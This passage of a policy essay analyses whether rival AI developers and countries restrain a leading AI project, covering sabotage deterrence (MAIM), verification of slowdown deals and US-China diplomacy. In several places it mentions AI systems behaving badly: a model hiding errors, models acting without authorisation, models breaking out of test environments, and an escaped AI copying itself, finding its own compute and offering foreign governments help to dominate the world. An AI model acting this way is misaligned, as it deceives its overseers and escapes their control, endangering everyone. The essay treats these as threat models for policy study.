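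Researchers disagree about how long a follower can wait before acting. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give a recursion months or years to produce superintelligence. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), warns that it could happen too quickly for anyone to identify it and respond. If a recursion takes a year, a follower can spend two months confirming it and another two arguing about what to do. If it takes three weeks, the follower's threat is empty because the recursion will be over before the follower can act.

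### Where is the red line?

Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to treat a recursion as a red line, a step that would justify sabotage. But AI takes over AI research gradually. MIRI calls this "salami slicing" because no single step is big enough to justify an attack. For example, METR estimates that Anthropic's models now improve almost twice as fast as before. If the estimate is right, part of the change that a red line should prevent has already happened, without a clear moment at which China could have objected.

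Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. American generals have indicated that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, and no country has tried to find out how destructive it would have to be. This is a good example of useful vagueness, but cyberattacks are an easier case because everybody notices when a power grid goes down. A government may not know when its research crosses a vague line, in which case the line can't deter it.

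MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power, which other countries can monitor. But this line would hold back all advanced AI, so it would restrict a careful leader as much as a reckless one.

### Would sabotage work?

The best-known precedent for this kind of attack is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. MIRI notes that it probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. If a similar attack destroyed 11% of a leader's chips, its research would slow by about 6% under the square-root rule from Parrack's figures, a loss of three weeks over a year. By the same rule, an attacker would have to disable three quarters of the leader's chips to halve its research speed. Attacks on the training itself may have even less effect, because developers can go back to a copy saved before the damage.

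In the two war games that MIRI mentions, the US and China commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept making progress, but more slowly. The players were guessing what governments would do, so this is weak evidence. But in *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), who are more favourable to deterrence, also expect it to slow AI down without permanently stopping it.

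A delay could still help a close follower a lot. If sabotage costs the leader six months, a follower six months behind can catch up, while one three years behind is still two and a half years behind. Theft also helps a country most if it has its own engineers and chips. So a country doesn't need an AI programme to sabotage the leader, but it gains much more from sabotage if it has a good one.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that the threat can slow a leader that refuses to back down. The leader would have to spend money and time protecting its data centres, leaving less for research. Some of that spending would be useful anyway, since better security also protects against theft.

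### Would a follower risk a war?

A follower that attacks the leader has to consider retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which said the US might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues likewise find it hard to imagine China or the US going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They think this could change if the rival were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion, and note that the US risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

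In March 2025, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticised the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, and Mazarr repeats several of their objections in his own essay. He says neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The threat might also make a leader go faster, since reaching superintelligence before the other side attacks may allow it to prevent the attack. Each government would grow more suspicious of the other, in what the three critics call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

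Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They have a point, because governments that fear domination will consider sabotage whether or not anyone has written a strategy for it. Hendrycks also wrote, in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, that countries would have less reason to attack if everyone were confident that the gap would stay small. That makes a close follower less dangerous than a distant and desperate one.

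China could plausibly secretly slow an American project, and the US would have to allow for that. But China probably couldn't stop the project without a war that Chinese leaders would be desperate to avoid. The threat also becomes less stable if the leading country protects its AI projects well. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes alone.

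Other strategists would rather protect countries from each other's AI than threaten to destroy it. Mazarr wants the US and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to make their own societies and data centres hard to cripple. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, makes a similar proposal. If a follower could survive whatever the leader did, the leader would gain less by winning and might feel less need to hurry. But the follower would also have given up its means of stopping a leader that hurried anyway.

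### Exposing hazards

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) lists scrutiny by rivals among the benefits of competition. Rivals have the expertise to spot a leader's malpractice and a reason to expose it. They may also publish safety research to look more responsible than others.

Suppose the leading developer in the opening case kept quiet after finding that its model hid errors. If the model was on sale, a follower could test it at once. If the leader used the model only in house, the follower would have to find the same fault in its own model, about six to nine months later. That finding would still help regulators and other developers, but by then the leader could have used the faulty model to build a successor.

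The follower must also want to publish the fault. It gains by embarrassing the leader, but if its own product has the same fault, it may prefer to keep quiet too. Chinese developers did not usually publish safety results in 2025. Many Americans would also distrust a Chinese company's claims about an American model, though others could check those claims if the model was public.

Chinese developers probably contribute more by letting people download their models. A researcher in Toronto or Berlin can take apart a model that is perhaps half a year behind the frontier, without asking anyone's permission, and look for faults that the leader's models may share. No US company offers this with its best models. (The same download lets somebody remove the safeguards.)

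In the summer of 2026, though, much of the public information about AI incidents came from independent testers. METR published an investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, and the UK's AI Security Institute published a report on a security incident of its own in late July. Neither builds frontier models. They needed skilled staff and access to the companies' models or records. A government can demand that access without funding a national competitor.

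### Somewhere else to go

A follower can also restrain the leader by offering customers and governments an alternative. The June order cut off Anthropic's foreign users less than two weeks after the company had extended access to Mythos to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) describes the episode as a stark reminder of how much other countries depend on American decisions.

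They call the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives the "frontier premium". Suppose the best American model saves a German manufacturer €10 million a year, and the best model it can download saves it €8 million. Then losing the American model costs the company €2 million a year, so a threat to cut off access has only a fifth of the force it would have without an alternative.

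For much office work, a model six to nine months behind is good enough to provide this protection. It is less useful for defending a country against cyberattacks, because the attacker may have a newer model. The protection is weakest in what Winter-Levy and colleagues call "Chokepoint World", where progress is fast and the gap is large. The US would then have the most reason to keep its best systems to itself, and other countries would have no good substitute.

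An alternative supplier doesn't necessarily make the leader safer. Customers leave because of high prices, bad service or sudden bans, but they are less likely to leave because a company takes risks that could harm everyone. Some will prefer a rival with looser safeguards. Forethought expects competition to reward safer systems only to the extent that customers want safety and can tell which systems are safe. A leader that keeps its strongest model for its own use also has no customers for that model to lose.

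### Accidents are harder to deter

These mechanisms all work by changing what the leader wants to do. They are fairly well suited to restraining a leader that wants to dominate other countries, because it has to consider whether it can succeed and what it could lose by trying. But a developer that is about to lose control of its AI thinks everything is fine, so it may carry on even if it sincerely agrees with its rivals that losing control would be a disaster.

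Hendrycks and Khoja respond that although a rival can't see whether the leader's AI is trustworthy, it may be able to see that the leader has let AI take over its research with hardly any human oversight. If the rival threatens to sabotage that practice, the leader has a reason to use safer methods even if it underestimates the danger. This is the best argument that a foreign rival could prevent accidents, and it depends on whether the rival can tell AI-run research from ordinary research.

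Threats would probably be useless against an AI that has escaped. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that deterrence requires an opponent that perceives threats and changes its behaviour to avoid punishment. An AI that can copy itself and find its own computing power may do neither. Followers could use their own AI to help contain it, but a six-month lag in AI would also leave their defences six months behind.

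A rival country could also give an escaped AI somewhere to go. Rendall and colleagues quote a suggestion by Lukas Gloor of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, that a superintelligent AI could send copies of its source code to foreign governments with little to lose and promise to help them dominate the world. Each capable follower is also one more developer that could have an accident, as in the unilateralist's curse.

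### A lead can buy caution or power

If followers mainly prevent domination and a lead mainly helps prevent accidents, then shortening the lead lowers the risk of domination but raises the risk of accidents. Forethought has explored this tradeoff by asking whether Western countries should merge their AI projects into one.

If three equal US companies pooled their computing power, then by the square-root rule their research would be about 1.7 times as fast as each company's is now. After a year, a Chinese developer that started six and a half months behind would be about 15 months behind, measured at its present pace. That would be enough time for a long pause, but also for developing weapons that nobody else had, and the people in charge would no longer face any competition at home.

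Forethought doubts that the merged project would gain so much time. China might merge its own projects, try harder to steal the American models or blockade Taiwan. The US government might also find it politically harder to pause after merging its companies to beat China. Forethought is more certain that the US would lose checks at home. Fewer experts outside the project could discover a secret loyalty, and nobody else would have comparable systems. The project could have formal checks and balances, but its leaders might ignore them once they had enough power. Forethought tentatively concludes that a merger would probably do more harm than good, though it calls the question very unclear.

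The comparison depends on how bad each outcome is. In a hypothetical case, cutting a leader's lead from 15 months to three lowers the chance that it seizes lasting power from 8% to 4%, but raises the chance of losing control of AI from 10% to 15%. If both outcomes are equally bad, the long lead is slightly better, with a total risk of 18% against 19%. If a seizure of power is more than 1.25 times as bad as a loss of control, the short lead is better. Nobody knows the real percentages. People who worry about human extinction will usually think losing control is worse.

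The US could have a long lead over China and still have several strong companies, which would check one another at home. The government could order all of them to pause together. This would protect Americans from a single company better than a close Chinese rival would, but it wouldn't reassure other countries that fear US domination.

### The debate about the spread of nuclear weapons

The most developed debate about whether more rivals make the world safer concerns nuclear weapons. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that states with nuclear weapons have strong reasons not to attack one another. In his view, a country needs only enough weapons that some would survive an attack and do terrible damage in return. Leaders can foresee that damage, so even aggressive ones become careful. Waltz thought a gradual spread was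 better than either a rapid spread or none.

Scott Sagan answered Kenneth Waltz in a book they wrote together, *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: A Debate* (1995). Sagan argued that organisations, not perfectly rational leaders, control weapons. Armed forces follow routines, protect their own interests and make mistakes. They may attack a rival before the rival's weapons are ready, leave their own weapons vulnerable, or start a war by accident.

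Sagan found a case from the Cuban missile crisis. On the night of 25 October 1962, a guard at an air force site in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, somebody had wired the alarm wrongly, so it sounded the signal for pilots to take off in fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

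Waltz and Sagan both found new evidence in India and Pakistan, which tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and fought a war in the Kargil district of Kashmir the next year. Waltz emphasised that the war stayed small, while Sagan emphasised that it happened at all and that Pakistan's army had planned a dangerous operation with little outside scrutiny.

Waltz's argument is the purest version of the counterweight case, but it applies poorly to AI. A country with 100 nuclear weapons can deter one with 5,000 because even a few explosions are bad enough. A country whose AI is nine months behind may have no comparable threat, since what matters in AI is often who is ahead. AI can also spread quickly, and beyond states, when anyone can download a strong model. Mazarr points out that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, because it needs each side to be able to strike first, whereas nuclear peace rested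 on each side's ability to strike back after an attack.

Sagan's worries apply better to AI. AI companies are young organisations in a hurry, and in 2026 both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did things their developers hadn't authorised. An AI system can also cause an accident during testing, whereas a nuclear weapon is fairly safe in its silo. More such organisations would make leaders think harder before attacking one another, as Waltz hoped, but there would also be more places where an accident could start.

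### Could middle powers build a counterweight?

The June cut-off increased interest in AI among middle powers, which are influential countries that are not superpowers, such as the UK, France, Japan and India. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) recommends that the UK promote cooperation between them. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that none of them can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that together they can keep real technological choices open.

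A shared frontier model would be the most direct check on the leader and the hardest to achieve. A joint project that starts two years behind would have to move 1.5 times as fast as the leader to be only six months behind after three years. That requires 2.25 times the leader's compute under the square-root rule. Copying would reduce the amount, but the middle powers would still need far more chips than they plan to buy, most of them from American companies. Their joint project wouldn't be able to restrain the leader for many years.

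In the *Journal of Democracy* in 2023, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposed an approach that depends less on followers catching up. He wanted a network of independent labs under multilateral oversight to work on defences against rogue AI. No single lab could then fail or abuse its power without the others noticing. The labs would need access to systems near the frontier, so they would need cooperation from the leader or its government, or would have to make do with models that anyone can download.

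Another option is for several governments, including the leader's, to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) together. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines this idea, and one of its papers, *An international project to develop AGI*, includes a draft treaty in plain English. In such a project, other countries would restrain the leader through votes and inspectors instead of rival models, and they would see much more of its work than a foreign follower could. But the project would also concentrate power. As Forethought asks about a merged Western project, what would make its managers respect the rules once they no longer needed anyone else?

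Some middle powers already have a different kind of influence, through the chip supply chain. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea make many of the chips and memory. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) lists this supply chain and independent evaluation among the areas where these countries matter. Winter-Levy and colleagues think that control over such bottlenecks is valuable in almost every future. Refusing to sell would slow the leader's growth without a cyberattack, but it would take months to have much effect because the leader could keep using the chips it has.

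These governments probably would not use that power to demand caution. Many of them depend on the US for their defence, and they worry about losing access to American models. Leicht wants Europe to combine its industrial expertise with American frontier models. The economist Caffarra (2026) argues in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* that this would only deepen Europe's dependence. Both are writing about how Europe can benefit from AI. A government that threatens to withhold chip-making machines to get the newest model sooner limits the leader's power over it, but gives the leader no reason to slow down.

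## Do followers make a joint slowdown easier or harder?

A follower that can't force the leader to slow down may still agree to slow down with it. On 6 December 2026 Amodei said the US should pause only as part of a global pause that included China. He called the chance of China joining "very low" but added that "we should try", according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). Betz's *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (2026) reports that he wants any such pause to be verifiable, and EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) reports that he doubts it would last.

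He thinks a looser slowdown is more realistic. In it, democracies would adopt security rules and export controls that also hold China back, and China would limit its own developers because powerful AI threatens the Communist Party.

A follower's strength both helps and hurts the chances of a deal to slow down. A leader can ignore a weak follower for a while, but that follower has little reason to accept a deal that keeps it in second place. A leader has to include a strong follower, but that follower would gain more by breaking the deal.

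### What each side gains by slowing down

Suppose a leading country and a follower each choose whether to race or slow down. Each values coming first at 100 points, coming second at 40 and a disaster at 0. If both make the same choice, a distant follower has a 10% chance of coming first, which rises to 30% if it races while the leader slows down. For a close follower, the chances are 40% and 80%. A follower that slows down alone never comes first.

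If the two governments aren't very afraid of AI, they put the chance of disaster at 2% when neither races, 6% when one does and 10% when both do. If they are afraid, they put it at 10%, 40% and 55%. The table gives the leader's expected points, then the follower's:

| Who races | Distant follower, little fear | Close follower, little fear | Distant follower, great fear | Close follower, great fear |
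|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 92, 45 | 74, 63 | 85, 41 | 68, 58 |
| Only the follower | 77, 55 | 49, 83 | 49, 35 | 31, 53 |
| Only the leader | 94, 38 | 94, 38 | 60, 24 | 60, 24 |
| Both | 85, 41 | 68, 58 | 42, 21 | 34, 29 |

When the countries have little fear, each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. A distant follower gains about 9 points by racing against a leader that has slowed down, and a close follower gains 20. The leader's gain from racing alone increases even more, from 2 points when the follower is distant to almost 20 when it is close.

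When countries greatly fear the dangers of AI and the follower is far behind, each is better off slowing down regardless of what the other does, so they hardly need a treaty. If the follower is close behind, each wants to slow down only if the other does, as in Carlsmith's stag hunt. They then need some way to check that they are both slowing down.

The governments may also disagree about the danger. If only the leader is afraid, the follower races regardless. A leader that is far ahead still slows down, because slowing down is worth 49 points to it and racing is worth 42. With a close follower, slowing down is worth 31 points and racing 34, so the leader races despite its fear.

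The table assumes that a joint slowdown leaves the follower its chance of coming first. Under a deal that removed this chance, a follower with little fear would get 39 points. It would get more if both countries raced (41 points if it were distant, 58 if it were close), so it would refuse the deal in either case. A follower with great fear would get 36 points from the deal. A distant one would keep to it by a narrow margin, since breaking it would bring 35 points, but a close one could get 53 by breaking it.

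All these numbers are invented, and a leader that hated second place more than assumed here would race more often. But they suggest that a close follower makes a deal both more necessary and harder to keep, and that a lot depends on whether both governments are afraid.

### Does China share the fear?

Chinese officials and state media mostly responded to Amodei's September essay with suspicion. *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), an article in the Communist Party newspaper *Global Times*, called the proposal a bid to keep market dominance. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told the newspaper that the leading companies wanted to turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned against "fear-mongering" when a reporter asked about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would be dangerous.

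The newspaper's evidence of insincerity included Anthropic's plans to go public and its enormous orders for computing power. Anthropic has since postponed pretraining its next model, which weakens the charge. But Amodei had asked for continued chip controls and stronger measures against distillation along with the slowdown. A Chinese reader could fairly take this as a plan to slow China much more than the US.

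*China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports a more detailed answer from Chinese advisers at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said, "Development is paramount." Gong Ke, who heads a government-linked AI strategy institute, wanted evidence and market forces to set the speed, rather than a handful of chief executives.

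Both men supported some limits. Gong proposed strict safety requirements like those in civil aviation. Gao would restrict systems that can exceed their original design or change their own objectives. Amodei also worries about such systems. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the panel, warned that companies might not know in advance when a model would exceed the boundaries they had set. If he is right, Gao's rule would be hard to apply, because a developer would have to recognise a dangerous system before finishing it.

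Some Chinese scientists have gone further. In Beijing in March 2024, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and others joined Western colleagues in proposing red lines for AI. One was that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. A government that enforced this rule would slow recursive self-improvement considerably, but the scientists who signed the statement don't make Chinese policy.

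Xi Jinping has also repeatedly said that AI must stay under human control. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that the Communist Party has a selfish reason to mean it, since a rogue AI that caused nationwide chaos could threaten the party's rule. The think tank suspects that the party worries less about Chinese developers, which the party believes it can control, than about an American company rushing out a model.

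That kind of fear doesn't necessarily make China willing to slow down. According to Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, Beijing's position is that the US is welcome to slow its own AI development if its models frighten it. He notes that self-improving AI doesn't yet seem imminent in China. A country that is behind can regard losing control as the leader's problem. If Chinese models catch up and start breaking out of Chinese test environments, the government may feel differently. A closer follower might therefore be more willing to slow down, though it would also gain more by cheating.

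Fear has helped rivals agree before. US and Soviet negotiators made no progress on nuclear weapons until the Cuban missile crisis, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. Within nine months of the crisis, the two countries had agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. Chinese leaders have had no comparable scare. The Center for American Progress wanted US officials to brief them on the attack on Hugging Face and answer their questions. The US would give up little by doing so, and in the example above, a follower's fear helps a deal more than anything else.

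### What have the two governments agreed?

On 8 September, before the talks began, Treasury Secretary Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to the Center for American Progress.

Trump hosted Xi in Washington later that month. They agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) notes that the summit left the countries' technology competition unresolved.

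Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance (*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Bessent said they agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xi called for more coordination on AI safety risks (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026), but Trump said the US opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

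None of this slows any developer. The agreement on military decisions extends a similar 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, and both governments can keep to it while racing. The incident channel could be more useful. If a Chinese model broke out of a test environment, a quick and honest report would give both governments a reason to be careful, though a government might prefer to hide the incident.

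The Center for American Progress had hoped the US and China would go further by defining a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing down and setting up a working group on pacing. It also wanted both countries to publish their research on alignment and control. The US might benefit from publishing even if China didn't, because Chinese developers could use the methods to make their own models safer. A leader would then have less reason to fear a follower catching up during a pause.

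Other observers expect modest results. Campbell (2026) argues in *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal* that a sweeping deal is unlikely but narrower cooperation on the worst risks is possible. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) write in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* that neither country is ready to slow down, but that they have plenty to talk about. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December.

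### Could threats get a deal?

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue that China won't accept a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place. They conclude that the US must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal.

A threat can work by making refusal worse for the follower. In the example above, a follower with little fear would accept even permanent second place if throttling cut its chance of winning an open race below 6%. To stop it from racing after the leader had slowed down, throttling would have to cut that chance below 3%. A distant follower's chance starts at 10% and a close one's at 40%, so threats are most promising against a follower that is still well behind.

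The US could threaten China's chip supply or its trade more broadly. But it can't threaten to withhold chips that it already withholds. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls again, including on foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The US could offer to relax the controls in return for a slowdown, but China could then race with the extra chips if the deal collapsed. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes a choice between bargaining with the controls and enforcing them firmly, and expects a policy somewhere in between.

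China also isn't buying many of the chips it is allowed to buy. Bessent described "a paucity of orders" for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip that the US licenses for sale to China, according to AsiaOne. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* reports that China's internet regulator told companies in 2025 not to buy Nvidia chips. Bessent thinks China's own chips are probably many years behind, so the threat still has some force. But each new round of controls gives China more reason to build its own.

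If the US restricted other trade, China could retaliate. Its deliveries of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, were already falling short in September, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) argues that fear of trade disruption was changing American chip controls a year ago. If China's leaders think the US would back down first, they won't make concessions to avoid a trade war.

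They would also have to believe that the throttling would stop once they agreed. The US began restricting advanced chips in 2022 to hold back China's military and its AI, and it was not offering a joint pause. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, reports that a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV has warned that safety talks could be another attempt at containment, and for this reason wants to keep them separate from the economic contest. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an American columnist recalls telling a Chinese counterpart about US-Soviet cooperation on nuclear weapons and hearing in reply, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

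A better offer might do more than a threat to persuade China to slow down. If both countries ran at half speed, China would stay second. If they instead agreed on a maximum capability, Chinese developers could continue until they reached it, while American ones waited. The US would give up its lead, which is a smaller loss when the lead is short. Similarly, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader with a short lead will let its rival catch up if it expects the rival to slow down afterwards. This offer answers Goldstein and Salib's objection about second place, though a US government that cares about winning probably wouldn't make it.

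### What would inspectors have to check?

How hard a deal is to verify depends on what it restricts. A ban on releasing dangerous models is the easiest to check, because releases are public. Inspectors checking a halt to large training runs need to know what companies are doing in their data centres. A rule like Anthropic's 14-day wait is harder still to check, since researchers could use a new model in ways that look like ordinary testing.

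Inspectors would start by counting chips. Satellites can find large data centres. Few factories make advanced chips, so sales records give a rough total for each country. Smuggling and China's own production make the total less certain.

They would also have to find out what the chips are doing. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they are training. Developers would keep a log of each training run, and inspectors would check whether the fingerprints from a sample of chips matched the logs. If 1% of a country's declared chips had taken part in a forbidden run, inspectors who examined 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

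Inspectors can't use sampling to find chips in an undeclared data centre, but a long lead makes some cheating tolerable. Suppose both countries stop, and China secretly keeps a tenth of its compute on frontier research. By the square-root rule, its research would continue at just under a third of its normal speed. If that normal speed matched the leader's, China would need about 20 months to close a gap of six and a half months, but only about six months to close a gap of two. Inspectors would therefore have less time to catch cheating by a close follower.

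China would need even better inspections of the US. If the US had nine times China's compute and hid a tenth of it, the hidden part would be almost as large as China's total.

Each side would also have to let foreign inspectors near its most valuable secrets. The US and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a ban on underground nuclear tests in 1963 because they disagreed about inspections. The US wanted seven a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. They instead banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the other's territory. An AI deal could similarly begin with limits on releasing models, which would take few inspectors to check.

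Each further capable country would add data centres to inspect and another government that might cheat. If each country independently had a 10% chance of running a secret programme undetected, the chance of at least one would be 19% with two countries, 34% with four and 47% with six. Each government would also have more rivals to cite as a reason for leaving the deal.

A country outside an agreement can weaken it too. The US, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958, without a treaty. France tested its first bomb in 1960, and the Soviet Union cited French testing when it resumed its tests in 1961.

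For now, an agreement between the US and China would cover every developer near the frontier. It would also have to cover the publication of models, because a company elsewhere can download a strong Chinese model and build on it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working* raises the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a possible template for the next two or three years. Most countries that signed the treaty agreed to forgo nuclear weapons and accept inspections in return for help with civilian nuclear power. An AI version might give countries access to the best models if they agree not to build their own. Those countries would want firm guarantees of access, because the US cut off Anthropic's foreign users in June.

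### Could US developers slow down first?

American developers could slow down together within their joint lead of about six months, and the US could try to bring China in later. This would start with the rivals that most limit each company's room to pause.

A slowdown by all the leading US companies would also help to answer one of China's demands. A CCTV post before the September talks said that the US must first prove that any rules bind its own companies. The Center for American Progress thinks the US has mostly done this already. The government has restricted American models while exempting China's open ones from its release framework, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. The slowdown would be much stronger proof, and outside evaluators who checked it would also learn how to check an international one.

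The disadvantage is that China would get an American slowdown without giving anything in return. In the example above, a distant follower with little fear gets 45 points if both countries slow down and 55 if only the leader does. The US could still threaten to speed up again, but China might doubt the threat or use the time to catch up.

The US would also face a stronger follower in later negotiations. If US developers ran at half speed for six months, their lead would shrink from six and a half months to between three and a half and five, depending on how closely China's speed is tied to theirs. China would then be harder to ignore and would have more to gain by cheating.

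The companies may need the government's help to go first. Under American competition law, rivals take a legal risk if they agree to limit their output, and Anthropic has asked for a "lawful, verifiable" way to coordinate. Bessent still wants US companies to keep their lead, which he sees as the best defence against attackers who use Chinese models.

Attempts to halt nuclear testing have both failed and succeeded. The halt that began in 1958 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ended it in September 1961 with a long series of tests that it had prepared in secret. In June 1963 Kennedy tried again, promising that the US would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries didn't. The Limited Test Ban Treaty followed within two months. Kennedy took little risk by going first, because the US would quickly have detected a Soviet test in the atmosphere and could have resumed its own.

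A slowdown of US developers could have a similar condition. They might run at half speed for three months and extend the slowdown only if China did something outsiders could check, such as declaring its largest data centres or withholding models above an agreed level. If China refused, the US would have lost at most a month and a half of its lead and could return to full speed still about five months ahead. Since China could hide a training run, the US would have to judge China by what it declared and released.
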